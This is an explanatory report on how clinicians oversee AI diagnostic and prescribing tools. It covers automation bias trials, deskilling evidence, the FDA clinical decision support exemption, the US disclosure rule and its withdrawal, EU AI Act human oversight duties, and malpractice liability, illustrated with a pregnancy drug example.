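Researchers can test such signals by inserting errors into the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the intervention was a reminder of the model's typical accuracy plus a color-coded confidence signal for each case. A trial like this needs to measure how often physicians accept correct advice as well as wrong advice,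 because a signal that makes them reject both is of little use. The results would apply to a hospital only if its software could produce equally accurate signals.

An "outside training data" notice can also introduce a new error when it fails to appear. If the detector misses half of the patients who are unlike those in the training data, doctors may trust the model more for those missed patients than they would have without a detector. The detector is likely to miss the woman with the unrecorded pregnancy.

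### Do clinicians lose the skill to check?

Physicians in the CORA study caught 31 of the tool's errors, all on questions they had already answered correctly on their own. If using a tool gradually makes doctors worse at working without it, they will also catch fewer of its mistakes.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a decline among doctors who perform colonoscopies. Four centers in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen, but continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference of 6 percentage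 points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The 19 doctors were experienced, so the result doesn't simply reflect beginners who had never learned to find polyps unaided. But the study was observational and had no comparison centers without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centers did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and nearly 1,400 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, although they did account for age and sex.

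Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively when the software is first turned off, but may recover quickly. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, test both groups without it, and test them again later to see whether any difference lasts.

Hospitals could try to preserve doctors' judgment by having them commit to an answer before they see the tool's. Everett and colleagues tested the AI as both a first and a second opinion, and *AI Consilium* reports that both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Doctors can therefore answer first and still benefit from the tool, though a trial with written cases can't show whether doing so preserves their skill over the years. In the running example, the doctor would ask about pregnancy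 and consider the treatment options before opening the model's recommendation.

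## What do the law and regulators expect of the clinician and the tool?

In the United States, leaving the decision with the clinician can free a tool from medical device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which takes some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. The developer of an exempt tool doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

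1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

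An advisory tool, which clinicians are free to ignore, can still be a medical device. Nurses could ignore every alert from COMPOSER, the sepsis model, but the FDA classes software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician. The FDA does so because such software gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision, which leaves the clinician little time to review the advice.

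### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's guidance, which is not legally binding, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions. Critics of the 2022 version argued that it added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced that version on January 6, 2026, and issued a minor correction on January 29. The agency did not ask for public comment before replacing it, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

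The main change concerns tools that give a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool had to offer more than one option to avoid regulation. The FDA still holds that a specific treatment instruction fails the third condition, but it now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Such a tool is still legally a device, and the FDA could start enforcing the rules without a change to the statute. The FDA's position is therefore narrower than the one in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), which reports that a tool with one recommendation can now count as exempt.

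The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. It doesn't intend to regulate software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that urgency now counts against a tool under the fourth condition instead of the third, so tools for urgent decisions still don't meet all the conditions.

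The FDA is concerned that urgency makes automation bias worse because clinicians have no time to consider other information. Cooley objects that the agency supports this with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That is weak support, although the experiments described earlier are better evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice, even when they aren't in a hurry.

### A pregnancy flag under the four conditions

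None of the FDA's examples involves a drug taken during pregnancy. The closest is an exempt tool that warns doctors against prescribing a certain type of beta blocker to patients with asthma. The table applies the conditions to a language model that flags the new drug in the running example.

| Condition | A flag that would probably meet it | A change that could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | The model reads notes, drug orders and a recorded pregnancy test result | It also analyzes an ultrasound scan |
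| 2. Medical information | It uses the current drug label and published studies | It uses information that nobody can trace to an accepted source |
| 3. Recommendation to a professional | "No human pregnancy data. Consider these alternatives." | "Stop this drug", when continuing is also reasonable |
| 4. Independent review | It shows its sources, the patient facts it used and what is missing | It shows only its conclusion, or advises on an emergency |

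The second and fourth conditions are the hardest for a language model to meet. If it answers from what it learned in training, nobody can be sure where the answer came from. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, including the groups of patients in whom its performance is untested. Few developers could describe all the data used to train a general-purpose model. But the FDA accepts other approaches if they let the professional review the basis for the advice. A flag that quotes the pregnancy section of the label gives the doctor something she can check.

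The FDA also recommends that the output show missing or unexpected inputs, as the line "Pregnancy status: not recorded" would. However, the fourth condition covers only the recommendations the software presents, so if the model fails to flag the drug, the doctor has no recommendation to review.

The model that suggested the drug has to pass the same test. Two of the FDA's examples show that a tool's status can depend on what it displays. One tool ranks approved drugs for cancer and the other ranks them for depression, both using a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the warnings on the drug labels, so it is exempt. The depression tool does none of these things, so it is a device. A doctor using a tool like the first could find out that the trials had excluded pregnant women, but only if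 she looked for that information.

Device status doesn't guarantee good evidence. The FDA had authorized more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, but randomized trials supported fewer than 2% of them, according to *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a commentary in The Regulatory Review by the head of the company Precoh.

### The US disclosure rule and its withdrawal

A separate US rule, HTI-1, applied to predictive tools whether or not they were medical devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic record software, finalized it in late 2023. Hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. The rule required developers of certified software to disclose 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, uses outside its scope, training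 and test data, and performance. Developers also had to assess and reduce the tool's risks. Language models that these developers supplied for decision support would probably have counted as predictive tools, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*.

Developers had to provide the attributes by the end of 2024, in plain language and "via direct display, drill down, or link out" (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). For the model in the example, the attributes could have included a statement that nobody had tested it in pregnant patients. But the statement could have been several clicks away from the prescription, so the doctor would have had to look for it. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

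ONC has withdrawn these requirements. It proposed the change in December 2025 as part of a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, and received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal. The American Hospital Association asked it to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The final rule, published in October 2026, is milder in many areas, removing 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. But The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that it removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duties, effective December 28, 2026.

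ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is plausible, since clinicians also ignore many warnings that appear on their screens. But the developers had an interest in ending the requirement, and The Regulatory Review argues that the disclosures were mainly for hospital purchasing staff and quality committees, who need comparable facts about competing products. A committee that reads "not tested in pregnancy" can add a pregnancy question for every patient, so the disclosure could be useful even if no doctor opened it.

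Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that commenters warned that healthcare providers would have to check products and negotiate for themselves. A large hospital system can probably do this more easily than a small clinic.

Developers who want the device exemption also have a reason to keep disclosing some of this information. Much like the withdrawn rule, the FDA's recommendations for the fourth condition cover the intended patients, the inputs, the data behind the tool and its known limits. But the FDA doesn't review exempt software before it goes on sale, so a hospital that wants to rely on these disclosures has to check them itself.

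### Human oversight in the EU

The US exemption reduces a developer's duties if a clinician can review the advice, whereas the EU's AI Act makes human oversight one of the developer's duties. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both.

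The people responsible for oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behavior
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

To understand the system's limits, the pregnant woman's doctor should know that its training data contained no pregnant patients. The right to disregard the output also fits an advisory design much better than a hard stop.

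These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists individually, such as the triage of emergency patients. The later date is for AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, including many medical devices, and would normally cover software that recommends drugs.

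Article 14 is unusual in naming a particular cognitive bias, automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences. One difficulty is that both the developer and the hospital can contribute to the bias. A doctor may accept bad advice because the screen makes it look certain, which the developer controls, or because she has 30 patients waiting, which the hospital controls. If both contribute, it is hard to say which organization failed in its duty.

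Making clinicians aware of automation bias may also do little to prevent it. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 randomized crossover study in which nearly half of clinicians' errors with AI were associated with its misleading effect. In interviews, all the clinicians denied that it had misled them. A hospital could train its doctors about the bias and document the training, and each doctor might still think it affected only her colleagues. Testing how many deliberately planted errors the doctors catch would be better evidence of effective oversight than attendance records.

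### Who is liable when the advice or the decision is wrong?

In malpractice cases, courts generally judge negligence by asking whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have in the same situation, though the details vary between countries and US states. Neither the tool's regulatory status nor the clinician's decision to follow or override its advice settles that question by itself.

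Suppose the doctor follows the model's advice, the woman takes the drug, and her baby has a birth defect. The doctor could point out that the software recommended the drug and gave no warning. The family could reply that a competent doctor would have asked about pregnancy before prescribing an untested drug to a woman of reproductive age. If the court agrees with the family, the doctor is at fault for not asking, and the software's recommendation gives her little protection.

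The family would also have to show that the drug caused the defect, which is difficult if nobody has studied the drug in pregnancy. Let $R_0$ be the usual risk of the defect and $R_1$ the risk with the drug. If the drug adds cases without preventing any, the share of affected, exposed babies whose defect is due to the drug is

$$\frac{R_1-R_0}{R_1}$$

US civil courts usually require a family to show that the drug more likely than not caused the defect. If the family has only these statistics, the drug must account for more than half of the defects in exposed babies, so the risk with the drug ($R_1$) must be more than twice the usual risk ($R_0$). If the drug raises the risk from 3% to 4%, it caused only a quarter of those defects. A family could therefore lose even if the doctor was careless and the drug does cause birth defects. Other evidence might help them, such as a rare pattern of defects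 typical of the drug.

Suppose the tool correctly warns that a better-studied drug is available, but the doctor overrides the warning. The software has probably recorded that she saw it, which gives the family evidence they would not otherwise have. The doctor's defense depends on her reasons. If the patient had already tried the better-studied drug without success and her untreated illness was dangerous, prescribing the new drug may have been reasonable, and a note written at the time would help show this.

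These records could make doctors too willing to accept alerts. A doctor who fears that every override will look bad in court may stop a drug the patient needs. She could also be liable for stopping it if the illness returns, but the connection with the alert may be less obvious. Reviewers found that most sampled overrides of drug interaction alerts in Boston were appropriate, so a court that treated an override as a sign of negligence would often be wrong.

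Patients may also sue the developer or the organization that used the tool. Developers can respond that they told clinicians to use their own judgment, which also helps a tool qualify for the US exemption. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues don't accept this defense for tools that in effect make the decision for the clinician. They point to a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealthcare over its alleged use of an algorithm that consistently chose the cheapest discharge plan. That case concerns an organization's use of software, so it gives little guidance about a doctor who followed bad advice in good faith.

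### Blame without time or information

Critics of formal oversight say it can leave the clinician with the blame for errors she had no real chance to catch. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and the tool makes two recommendations for each. If checking the basis for each recommendation takes three minutes, checking them all would take two hours. If she doesn't have that time, she will have to accept or reject many recommendations unchecked, and the record will still show that she made the final decision.

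The FDA recognizes that clinicians may lack the time to check a tool's advice in an emergency, but not in an overcrowded clinic. Its examples of exempt tools assume that the professional will have "sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies. An exemption depends on the use the developer intends, so a tool doesn't lose it just because a hospital gives its doctors too little time. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, similarly says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

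The argument against removing the clinician is that nobody who knows the patient would then be accountable. A developer can answer for how the model performs across thousands of people, but not for what is right for this woman. She has a right to decide what risks to take, and she needs someone to explain what researchers don't know about the drug and what could happen if she goes without it. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues add that making users more accountable is one way to reduce complacency, though they also recommend better working conditions and less mental strain.

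This is a good argument for keeping a clinician involved, but not for holding her responsible for everything. Accountability can make a clinician more careful only about things she can find out or change. In the running example, she could have asked about the pregnancy, so it is fair to hold her responsible for not asking. She could not have known that the training data included no pregnant patients unless the developer disclosed it and the hospital put the warning where she would see it. If the developer or the hospital failed to do its part, it should bear that share of the responsibility.
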